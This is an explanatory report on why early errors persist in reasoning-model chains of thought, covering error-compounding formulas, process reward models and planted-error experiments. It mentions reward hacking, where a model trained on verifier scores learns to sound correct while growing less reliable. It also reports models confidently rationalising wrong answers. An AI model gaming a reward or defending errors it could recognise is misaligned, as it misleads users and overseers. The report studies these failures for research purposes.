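# Early Errors in Reasoning Models: Why They Persist, What They Cost and Whether Checking Each Step Helps

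## What a reasoning model is and what is claimed about its early errors

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it gives a final answer. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models tend to do better than ordinary language models on mathematics, logic and programming, but they still make mistakes in their steps. Many researchers report that a mistake near the start is unusually harmful because the model builds on it, writes justifications for it, and continues for thousands of words toward a solution that can no longer be correct. Other researchers find that models correct such mistakes quite often. The usual proposed remedy is to check each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer.

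### How the text comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes everything written so far and computes a probability for every possible next token; a sampling program picks one, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. For a question x and tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole text is a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

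The full text of one chain of reasoning is a trace, and the part already written is the prefix. Every factor in the product depends on the prefix before it, so a false line near the start affects everything after it. The model cannot erase that line. Kim (2025) points out in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that a model that writes this way has to deal with a mistake mainly by writing more tokens after it.

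Long traces became common through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces attempts, a program scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its training procedure, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model in training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 traces for each question. A rule-based program compared each final answer with the known one and checked the formatting, but nothing scored the reasoning.

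The update scored each trace by subtracting the group's mean reward from the trace's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 traces are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right trace then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The same score applies to every step in a trace, so a false step in a trace that reached the right answer is reinforced as much as the true steps around it.

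During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew steadily longer. Reflective words such as "check", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and spiked after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek doubled the maximum trace length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders what it has written.

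The word "wait" in a reasoning model's output does not establish that the model is checking itself, or that reinforcement learning taught it to. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) ran R1-Zero's starting model on 500 mathematics problems and found "wait" and "aha" in the output before any reinforcement learning. It also found that more frequent self-reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models without the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17. Models usually pick up the word from training data, often data that contains reasoning traces, and some reinforcement-learning recipes then make it more frequent.

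Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in the prefixes of one such model. "Wait" followed within two sentences in 73.7% of cases, but it also followed 25.4% of error-free prefixes. The word is therefore some evidence of an error, but its frequency alone cannot show whether the text after it corrects anything.

### The claim in four parts

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* that, in many failed traces, an early wrong commitment dominates the rest of the text, later attempts at verification fail to revise it, the model elaborates a consistent but incorrect solution, and it uses a large number of tokens doing so without result. Any of these four claims could be true while another is false.

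One claim is that errors arise early. Testing it requires finding the first error, the earliest step that is wrong given what precedes it. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that many failures stem from flaws at the beginning rather than mistakes mid-chain, and Chen and colleagues place 44.4% of their traps in the first fifth of the trace. Such figures depend on what counts as a step, and there is no agreed unit. Chen and colleagues cut traces at paragraph breaks. Liao and colleagues cut at the word "Alternatively" in some experiments and in another took the first 512 tokens as the first step, so "the first step" can be a sentence or most of a page. Chen and colleagues' traps are also a narrower category than first errors, because they exclude minor arithmetic slips and include only wrong assumptions or unjustified leaps that restrict everything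 after them.

Persistence is the share of traces containing a wrong step that still end in a wrong answer. The opposite is recovery, in which the model undoes the step and reaches the right answer. *TuringSpace* (2026), a study of models solving interactive CAPTCHA puzzles from screenshots, traced each failure to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. Models switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. This is strong evidence about how models fail but weaker evidence about persistence, because a tally of failures leaves out the attempts in which a model made an error, fixed it and succeeded. Researchers who plant errors on purpose can count both outcomes, and some report the opposite result. Kim observed robust self-correction across a range of open models, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust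 to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly withstand such interventions.

Reasoning models are said to rationalise their early errors, meaning that later steps support or elaborate the wrong step instead of testing it. An error can also persist without rationalisation if the trace never mentions it again. In *TuringSpace*, 58 attempts reached the correct solution at some point in the reasoning, and 36 of them went back to the original wrong belief.

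Tokens written after an error are wasted if the trace is doomed, meaning that the model has almost no chance of reaching a right answer by continuing from what it has written so far. Stopping a doomed trace improves the odds of a right answer only if using the same tokens elsewhere, such as on a fresh attempt, would be more likely to succeed. If the problem is far beyond the model's ability, a fresh attempt will fail too, so stopping saves money but doesn't improve accuracy.

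### A small example

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or 8? There are 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8. Adding them counts some numbers twice, namely the multiples of 24, which is the least common multiple of 6 and 8. There are four of these: 24, 48, 72 and 96. So the count is 16 + 12 − 4 = 24. (That the answer equals the common multiple is a coincidence.)

Now suppose a model writes this:

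1. A number divisible by both 6 and 8 is a multiple of 6 × 8 = 48.
2. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100.
3. There are 12 multiples of 8.
4. There are 2 multiples of 48.
5. The count is 16 + 12 − 2 = 26.
6. Wait, let me check. 16 + 12 is 28, and 28 − 2 is 26. Confirmed.

Step 1 is the first error. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are true, and the arithmetic in step 5 is correct for the numbers it uses. Step 6 checks the calculation and passes because the calculation is correct, and repeating the sum would give 26 every time. A one-line check of step 1 would expose the error, because 24 is divisible by both 6 and 8 but is not a multiple of 48.

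The model could also recover by listing the twelve multiples of 8 and striking out the four that are also multiples of 6. This gives 16 + 8 = 24, which contradicts the 26 above and gives the model a reason to check its earlier steps. If it instead writes that 48 must be right because the product of two numbers is always a common multiple of both, that is rationalisation. The premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, since the question depends on the smallest common multiple.

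### Verifiers and the labels behind them

A verifier is anything that judges whether a step or an answer is right: a person, a program that compares answers, or another model. Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only, and process supervision is feedback on each step. In the example, outcome supervision shows only that 26 is wrong, while process supervision also shows that the error is in step 1.

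Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained verifiers on outcome feedback and on process feedback, following a comparison by Uesato and colleagues (2022). An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution. Its labels usually come from an automatic check of the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is labelled good. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. For this PRM, people labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, and training used these labels only up to the first incorrect step.

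To compare solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Suppose a PRM gives step 1 of the example above a probability of 0.2 and each of the next four steps 0.95. The solution scores 0.2 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.16. A version that used 24 instead of 48, with each of the five steps at 0.95, would score about 0.77. The product also shrinks as solutions get longer. A hundred steps at 0.99 each score only about 0.37, which matters for reasoning models because their traces are long.

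Majority voting and best-of-N are the two standard ways to use extra samples on a question. Majority voting takes the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. If a model attempts the divisibility question eight times and five attempts contain the 48 mistake, majority voting returns 26, while best-of-8 with the PRM just described returns 24.

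### A correct step and a promising prefix

Step correctness is whether a step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Prefix value is the probability that a given model, continuing from a prefix, reaches the right answer:

V(x, s₁ … sₜ) = P(final answer correct | x, s₁ … sₜ)

Researchers estimate the chance of success from a given prefix with rollouts. Each rollout is one sampled continuation from the prefix to a final answer. Chen and colleagues ran 36 for each trace. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 8 for each step. If 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, the estimate is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.15.

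The two quantities come apart in both directions, as the example shows (the values are illustrative):

| Last step written | Correct? | Prefix value |
|---|---|---|
| "The common multiples of 6 and 8 are the multiples of 24." | Yes | High |
| "48 is a common multiple of 6 and 8." | Yes | Lower: the next line may treat 48 as the smallest |
| "The common multiples are the multiples of 48", from a model that seldom tests earlier steps | No | Near zero |
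| The same sentence, from a model that often tests them | No | Possibly high |

A step's correctness depends only on the text, but its value also depends on the model that continues the solution. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a valid step that follows a fatal mistake scores 1 for correctness and 0 for value. Steps 2 and 3 of the 48 solution would score the same way if the model never goes back to correct the mistake.

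Much confusion comes from using "PRM" for both models that score whether a step is correct and models that score how likely it is to lead to a right final answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note this in a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* and use the first meaning, as Lightman and colleagues did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) define the score as the probability of a right final answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that mixing the two meanings harms verifiers. In one of their labelling schemes, a step counted as correct if any of its 8 rollouts reached the right answer, so a false step could pass if just one rollout recovered from the error.

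Step correctness is also harder to define when a trace contains second thoughts. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) noted that earlier work had no formal definition and proposed two axioms: if every step is correct, the answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the answer is wrong. The second axiom rules out recovery, so "errors persist" becomes true by definition. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) keeps a similar rule for solutions without backtracking, but acknowledges that when a model backtracks, a later step may correct an earlier mistake.

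Labelling instructions differ on whether a step that is later corrected counts as an error. If a model writes 48 and later changes it to 24, the instructions in *OPV* (2025) count the original step as correct, provided the revision is sound. Those in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) count it as incorrect, even if the final answer is right. A recovery rate calculated from *OPV*-style labels would be too low, because corrected errors are not labelled as errors.

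### Three uses of step checks

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes using verifiers to re-rank finished solutions, to guide a search while a solution is still being written, and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at the others.

To choose among finished traces, a verifier only has to rank them well. It is given each whole solution, including the final answer, and doesn't have to locate the error in a bad one. The natural test is whether its choices beat majority voting on the same samples. Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM trained on rollout labels with one trained on human step labels. When choosing among eight solutions, the rollout-trained PRM averaged 65.9% and the human-labelled one 64.9%, both below majority voting at 66.2%. The human-labelled PRM was much better at finding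 the first error, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

Stopping or redirecting an unfinished trace is harder, because the verifier has only the prefix and a false alarm can end a trace that was about to succeed. Prefix value matters more here than correctness, since a wrong step that the model is likely to correct later may need no interruption. Liao and colleagues take this approach, scoring many short openings and continuing only the most promising. The relevant measures are final accuracy and total tokens, including those used for discarded openings and for checking.

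When a verifier's scores are used in training, the model changes in response to them. A verifier that is accurate on ordinary traces can then fail on traces that training has shaped to score well, which is called reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM which rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because of reward hacking and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. The trained model's performance has to improve by some measure other than the verifier's own score. Gadetsky and colleagues tested one verifier both for choosing among solutions and as a training reward. It beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points when choosing among 256 solutions from a small Llama model. As a training reward, it still led to reward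 hacking in some runs, though less often than a PRM trained on ground-truth labels.

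## Why an early error can persist: arguments from probability and training

The simplest argument that errors ruin long outputs comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. He concluded that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

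The same formula applies to steps. If each step is right with probability p, then n steps are all right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, 50 steps succeed with probability 0.36 and 500 steps with a probability of about 1 in 24,000. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for length. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is

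H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, this horizon is about 34 steps at p = 0.98, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues used the same mathematics as LeCun but drew the more hopeful conclusion that once steps are reliable, a small gain in accuracy allows much longer tasks.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that nothing ever repairs them. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". The formula also ignores repairs, so a trace that uses 48 as the least common multiple and later replaces it with 24 counts as a failure under pⁿ, although its final answer is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether the assumptions describe real systems, particularly those with a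 verifier. The assumptions fit long traces poorly. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a trace of 10,000 tokens would be free of errors about once in 22,000 attempts, so a model that often succeeds at that length must either have a far lower error rate or make many errors that are harmless or get repaired.

### Adding recovery

Suppose that a trace is always either on track or off track. At each step, an on-track trace goes wrong with probability e and an off-track trace recovers with probability r. If aₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

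aₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)aₙ + r(1 − aₙ)

A trace that starts on track has a₀ = 1, and the solution is

aₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)](1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r = 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. For any constant r above zero, the chance of success levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. In the table, the error rate stays at 0.02 and only the recovery rate changes.

| Recovery rate per step | On track after 50 steps | On track after 500 steps |
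|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

All three rows describe models that make mistakes equally often. Whether long traces are hopeless therefore depends mostly on how often the model recovers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent formula for a simpler process, in which a model answers a question and then answers it again in each later round. They measured how often a right answer stayed right (1 − e) and how often a wrong one became right (r) in a single round, and used these rates to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured curves for eight models. As the formula implies, accuracy converged to the same level regardless of starting accuracy.

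This is good evidence for the formula where its conditions hold. But Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer in each round, so no record of earlier mistakes built up to affect the next attempt. A reasoning model generates each step from its whole prefix, and they did not test long chains of thought.

### What the two-state model leaves out

If r is constant, an early error is the least dangerous kind, because it leaves the most steps to recover. At r = 0.1, an error made five steps before the end has a 59% chance of surviving, while one made 50 steps before has a 0.5% chance. The claim that early errors are especially harmful must therefore depend on something the two-state model omits.

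Recovery may get harder as the model builds on the error. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.1 at the first step after a mistake and then falls by 10% of its current value with each further step. About 36% of mistakes would then never be corrected, however long the trace. The model would keep making new permanent errors, and the chance of success would again fall toward zero, though more slowly than under pⁿ.

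Limited time to correct an error has a similar effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state, irreversible failure, which an off-track run enters with probability 0.05 per step. With an error rate of 0.03, raising the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. These rates are illustrative, not measured. Even with the higher recovery rate, survival falls to about 1% by step 1,000, because every error may become irreversible before the model corrects it.

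The error rate may also change over the course of the chain. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives a lower bound on the chance of error at each step, and the bound rises with the length of the chain. This gives a reason to doubt that e is constant, though it doesn't prove that the actual rate rises. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also treats reasoning as a chain of states, a more basic simplification that the paper acknowledges. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, uses the whole preceding text and not just a summary of its current state.

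Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the independence assumption with about 200,000 prompts on DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's Gemini models. The tasks were repetitive and had definite answers, such as addition and reversing a list. The pⁿ curve fitted the results poorly. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier tokens. In their model, small inaccuracies in attention accumulate over the text, and a wrong token appears when the total crosses a threshold. The errors are correlated because the same inaccuracies recur throughout.

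Their formula has two fitted parameters: a noise rate v and the number of directions in which an error can push the output. With two such directions it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(vc²))

where c is the length of the task. At v = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for length 50, 63% for length 100 and 22% for length 200. Independent errors that gave the same 98% at length 50 would still give 93% at length 200. Correlation can therefore make moderately long tasks much harder than pⁿ predicts, without any single early mistake being responsible. The formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely in one case, and contest mathematics is a good deal less repetitive than adding digits.

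Errors also differ in importance. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose that only 5% to 10% of tokens account for most of the risk of error. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 each have a 1% chance of error and the others have none, the whole text is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens have that error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that after a mistake on one of these key tokens, the later text stays consistent with the mistake. This would explain why early errors matter if the key tokens come early, for instance where the model chooses its method. But they assembled the idea from other researchers' findings, and nobody has yet measured its parameters together on one benchmark.

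The value of r can also vary with how often a model writes out the current state of a problem. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), models that did this often tended to carry an error from one state into the next. Models that did it less often were more likely to recover, but their intermediate steps were correct less often. Writing more intermediate results can thus make each one more reliable but also give a mistake more influence over later steps.

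### Why recovery might be rare

A language model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text. In most text, each sentence agrees with the ones before it. After "the common multiples are the multiples of 48", the next line is much more likely to count those multiples than to dispute the claim. This training rewards a probable continuation whether or not the preceding text is true. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this makes a model more likely to err when its context already contains errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

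Training also differs from use. During this first stage of training, the prefix is always text from the training data, whereas in use it is the model's own output, including kinds of mistakes that the training data may never have contained. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Models may learn little about recovery from their training data. An author who finds a mistake in a proof usually fixes it before publishing, so a model trained on finished solutions sees few examples of someone noticing an error and correcting it. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* makes a similar argument in reply to LeCun, attributing the problem to the training data and not to writing one token at a time. If that is right, better data could raise r without any redesign. LeCun says in the podcast that extra training can cover the questions people commonly ask but not the enormous number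 of unusual ones. Examples of recovery are also less scarce than they were. Kou and colleagues found that much recent training data contains reasoning traces with words such as "wait". At least some of those traces include real corrections.

Grading encourages models to sound confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing, so guessing always scores higher on average. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. DeepSeek's accuracy reward for R1-Zero had the same bias, since a trace that ended in "I don't know" would have scored no better than a wrong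 one.

This explains confident wrong answers better than it explains persistent errors. In the divisibility example, a check that changes 26 to 24 also earns the point, so the grading rule does not discourage checking. It does discourage expressing any uncertainty that remains after the check.

### A theory based on attention

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation for a specific failure: a model corrects an error that it sees in a user's message but misses the same error in its own output. They represent the model's internal state after token t as a list of numbers, hₜ, and assume that each new token updates it by addition:

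hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, earlier tokens)

For each update, a matrix J describes how a small change in the old state alters the new one. Multiplying these matrices over the whole trace gives a matrix F that describes how a small early error affects the final state. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, when F is applied repeatedly, some errors grow if ρ is above 1 and all errors fade if ρ is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also assume that the effect of each update is bounded, that F has a single largest eigenvalue and, for their results on reinforcement learning, that each training update is limited in size.

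The assumption about addition is doubtful because a standard transformer makes these additions from layer to layer at each token's position, not from one token to the next. Fading is also weak evidence of correction. If every small change fades, the effect of a true early step fades too, and the effect of a false step can fade without the model recognizing the error.

According to a second theorem, a prompt such as "Wait" triggers correction only if its effect on the internal state is larger than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but the calculation in the proof requires the effect to be smaller. The threshold is also zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so any word would pass it in exactly the models that are supposed to have the blind spot.

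Petrova and Vejsiu's theory is best treated as a conjecture, although they do report a pattern that fits it. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had estimated ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and missed 64.2% and 61.5% of their own errors. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had values of 0.74 and 0.81 and missed 7.4% and 9.8%. However, the paper gives 64.5% as the average across these four models before any intervention, while the four individual figures average about 36%.

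Petrova and Vejsiu credit the lower rates to reinforcement learning and argue that imitating error-free solutions cannot teach a model to correct its mistakes. But DeepSeek made its distilled models by training smaller models to imitate R1's traces, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller models. If the 9.8% figure is right, imitation can teach correction when the examples contain corrections.

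### Reinforcement learning on final answers

The main argument against errors persisting is that reinforcement learning directly rewards recovery. Suppose a model writes 16 traces for the divisibility question, all of them use 48, and two correct the mistake and reach 24. Under DeepSeek's scoring rule, each of those two scores about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. The update then makes everything in the two successful traces more likely, including the correction. Recoveries score highest when they are rare, so training reinforces each one most strongly when r is low but not zero.

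Reinforcement learning can't reinforce recovery from an early error if no sampled trace recovers. If all 16 traces in a group fail, they get the same reward, so the update doesn't favor any of them. When 1% of traces recover, only about 15% of such groups contain even one recovery. A reward for the final answer alone also doesn't penalize the tokens generated before the correction.

Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes in the context did not affect reasoning models, which supports the argument. They also measured how many steps of a simple running sum models could complete in one response. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it answered without reasoning first, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, completed more than 2,100. By the horizon formula, a model that never recovered from errors would need an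 error rate of about 0.03% per step to succeed half the time at 2,100 steps.

A model can have a longer horizon because it makes fewer errors or because it repairs more of them, and the horizon alone does not show which. A model with a per-step error rate of e = 0.02 and a recovery rate of r = 0.1 succeeds on 83% of 50-step problems, and so does a model with e = 0.0036 and no recovery. On 500-step problems, the first model still succeeds 83% of the time, but the second succeeds only 16% of the time. Miranda proposes comparing how well the formulas with and without recovery fit success rates at different lengths, but has not yet published results.

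## Experiments that plant an error in the reasoning

Researchers can measure how well a model recovers from errors, separately from how often it makes them, by planting an error themselves. They write a wrong step into a reasoning trace, let the model continue, and compare its accuracy with that of a control run that has a correct step in the same place. If nothing else differs between the runs, the planted error caused any drop in accuracy.

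These experiments cannot show how often a model's own mistakes persist. A model that calculates the least common multiple of 6 and 8 as 48 will probably approve that step when it checks, but it may easily spot a planted error that it would never have made. Planted text can also disturb a model by being unfamiliar. To limit this, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* had a language model write each wrong step in the style of the steps before it. It also tested paraphrases that kept the full content of a trace, which helps separate the effect of an error from the effect of new wording.

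A model can reach the right final answer without noticing a planted error. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the planted error is that cells produce energy in the Golgi apparatus. The model may contradict this claim, follow it to the wrong answer, or ignore it and continue reasoning about mitochondria. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often answer correctly even when a planted error has corrupted their written reasoning. Accuracy after a planted error therefore tends to overstate how often models find and correct it.

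### Hallucination snowballing

Before reasoning models existed, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied the persistence of errors. It used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were likely to get wrong, rather than planting errors. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the answer was always no. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, and the answer was always no.

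Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 17%. Their explanations then supported the wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and wrote that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.)

Zhang and colleagues asked each model about its own false claims in a new conversation, for instance whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models had often defended a wrong answer with statements they could recognize as false, which Zhang and colleagues call hallucination snowballing. Since every claim was false, a general tendency to answer "no" would also have raised both figures.

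Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions made the models reason before answering and removed most of the errors. The error rate fell to zero on senators, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. Much of the original problem therefore came from answering first, which reasoning models do not normally do. But a mistake within the reasoning could also lead to further mistakes. ChatGPT once listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the nonexistent one as the only promising route. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

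### The same error in a user's message and in the model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, turned this observation into a controlled experiment. He placed an identical error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions (286 cases) to faulty solutions of school word problems (1,313) and real model mistakes from Lightman and colleagues' step-labeled data (448). If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it has the necessary knowledge and fails to use it. Tsui's measure of this failure is

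blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 ordinary models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, the same number as Petrova and Vejsiu's puzzling average for their four models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The change was large for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning off, it reached the right answer after 4.5% of its own planted errors. That rose to 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning on.

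Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since most examples in ordinary instruction datasets contain no words of correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics and the test was mostly mathematical.

A model can have a small blind spot and still recover poorly. On the real mistakes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 49.1% of the time when the error was the user's and 48.9% when it was its own. Its blind spot was therefore close to zero, but it failed to recover from about half of the errors. On the trivial questions, the same model scored 90.6% with the user's errors and 46.2% with its own, a blind spot of 49%. So even training on R1's traces did not remove the effect everywhere.

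Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when he moved them into a user's message. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that models could have caught, and warns that 64.5% does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The low rate suggests that many natural errors survive because the models can't recognize them as errors, which adding "Wait" cannot fix. The rate is also far below the 67% and 87% for ChatGPT and GPT-4, probably in part because those models only had to judge one isolated claim, while the models Tsui tested had to find the error first.

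### Lost at the beginning

Liao and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated self-correction in reasoning models. Using 60 AIME questions, they first compared the wording of each step with that of the final conclusion. In five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the first step was the most similar to the conclusion. This suggests that the first step sets the direction of the reasoning, but similar wording does not establish that it influenced the conclusion.

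They then sampled 64 traces for each question and discarded questions on which all 64 were right or all were wrong. That left 38 questions for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. After the first step of each trace, they stopped the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. When this forced answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full trace was 40% lower on average. The drop was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest. The correlation between the correctness of the forced answer and that of the final answer was 0.60.

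A forced answer may be wrong because the first step is incomplete, not because it contains an error. In the divisibility example, a model that has correctly counted 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8 might answer 28 if stopped there. The first step also varied in length because it ended at the word "Alternatively", which may appear late in a trace or never. In such a trace, the "first step" includes most or all of the solution, so it naturally predicts the outcome. The 40% figure shows that traces that get close to the answer early tend to finish well, but it does not measure how often early errors persist.

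In their second experiment, Liao and colleagues planted errors. They took the written conclusion of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They placed this text at the start of the reasoning, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue. The control used the same text with the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy after correct text (%) | Accuracy after altered text (%) | Drop (points) |
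|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 95.4 | 64.4 | 31.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 94.8 | 28.5 | 66.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 100.0 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0 | 74.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 | 78.7 | 21.3 |

Only the number changed, so that change caused these drops. The size of the effect is less clear because the control text contains a worked solution with the right answer, which raises accuracy above what the model would achieve alone. A run with no planted text would have shown how far the error lowered accuracy from the model's normal level. The largest models in each family still reached the right answer about four times out of five. Recovery did not rise steadily with size, since the distilled 7B model did much worse than the 1.5B one.

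The planted error also changes a result but leaves the premises intact, as if a solution to the divisibility question read 16 + 12 − 4 = 25. Repeating the sum exposes this error, but not the mistake of using 48 as the common multiple. The table therefore provides little evidence about false assumptions, which may be harder to undo.

Liao and colleagues used their findings to reduce computation. They generated 64 openings of 512 tokens, scored them with a PRM and continued only the best 16. Majority voting over those 16 traces was about as accurate as voting over 64 full traces (−0.8 to +1.1 points across six models) and used less than 30% of the tokens. Most of the reduction came from sampling fewer traces. Sixteen traces chosen without scoring used 25% of the tokens and lost only 1.7 to 2.5 points. Scoring the openings therefore added 0.9 to 3.3 points, which is useful but less than one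 might expect from the 40% figure.

### Beginnings taken from failed traces

A more natural test starts from text the model wrote itself. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took ten failed traces from each of several models, on ten AIME 2024 questions that the model sometimes solved. It kept the first 15% of the tokens in each trace and sampled 16 continuations from each. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the models started fresh. The paper calls this the prefix dominance trap.

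These beginnings are more realistic than altered numbers, but nobody checked whether they contained an error. Some may have been correct but used a method that the model could not finish. Each model had only ten beginnings, so one or two unusual questions could also shift the average noticeably.

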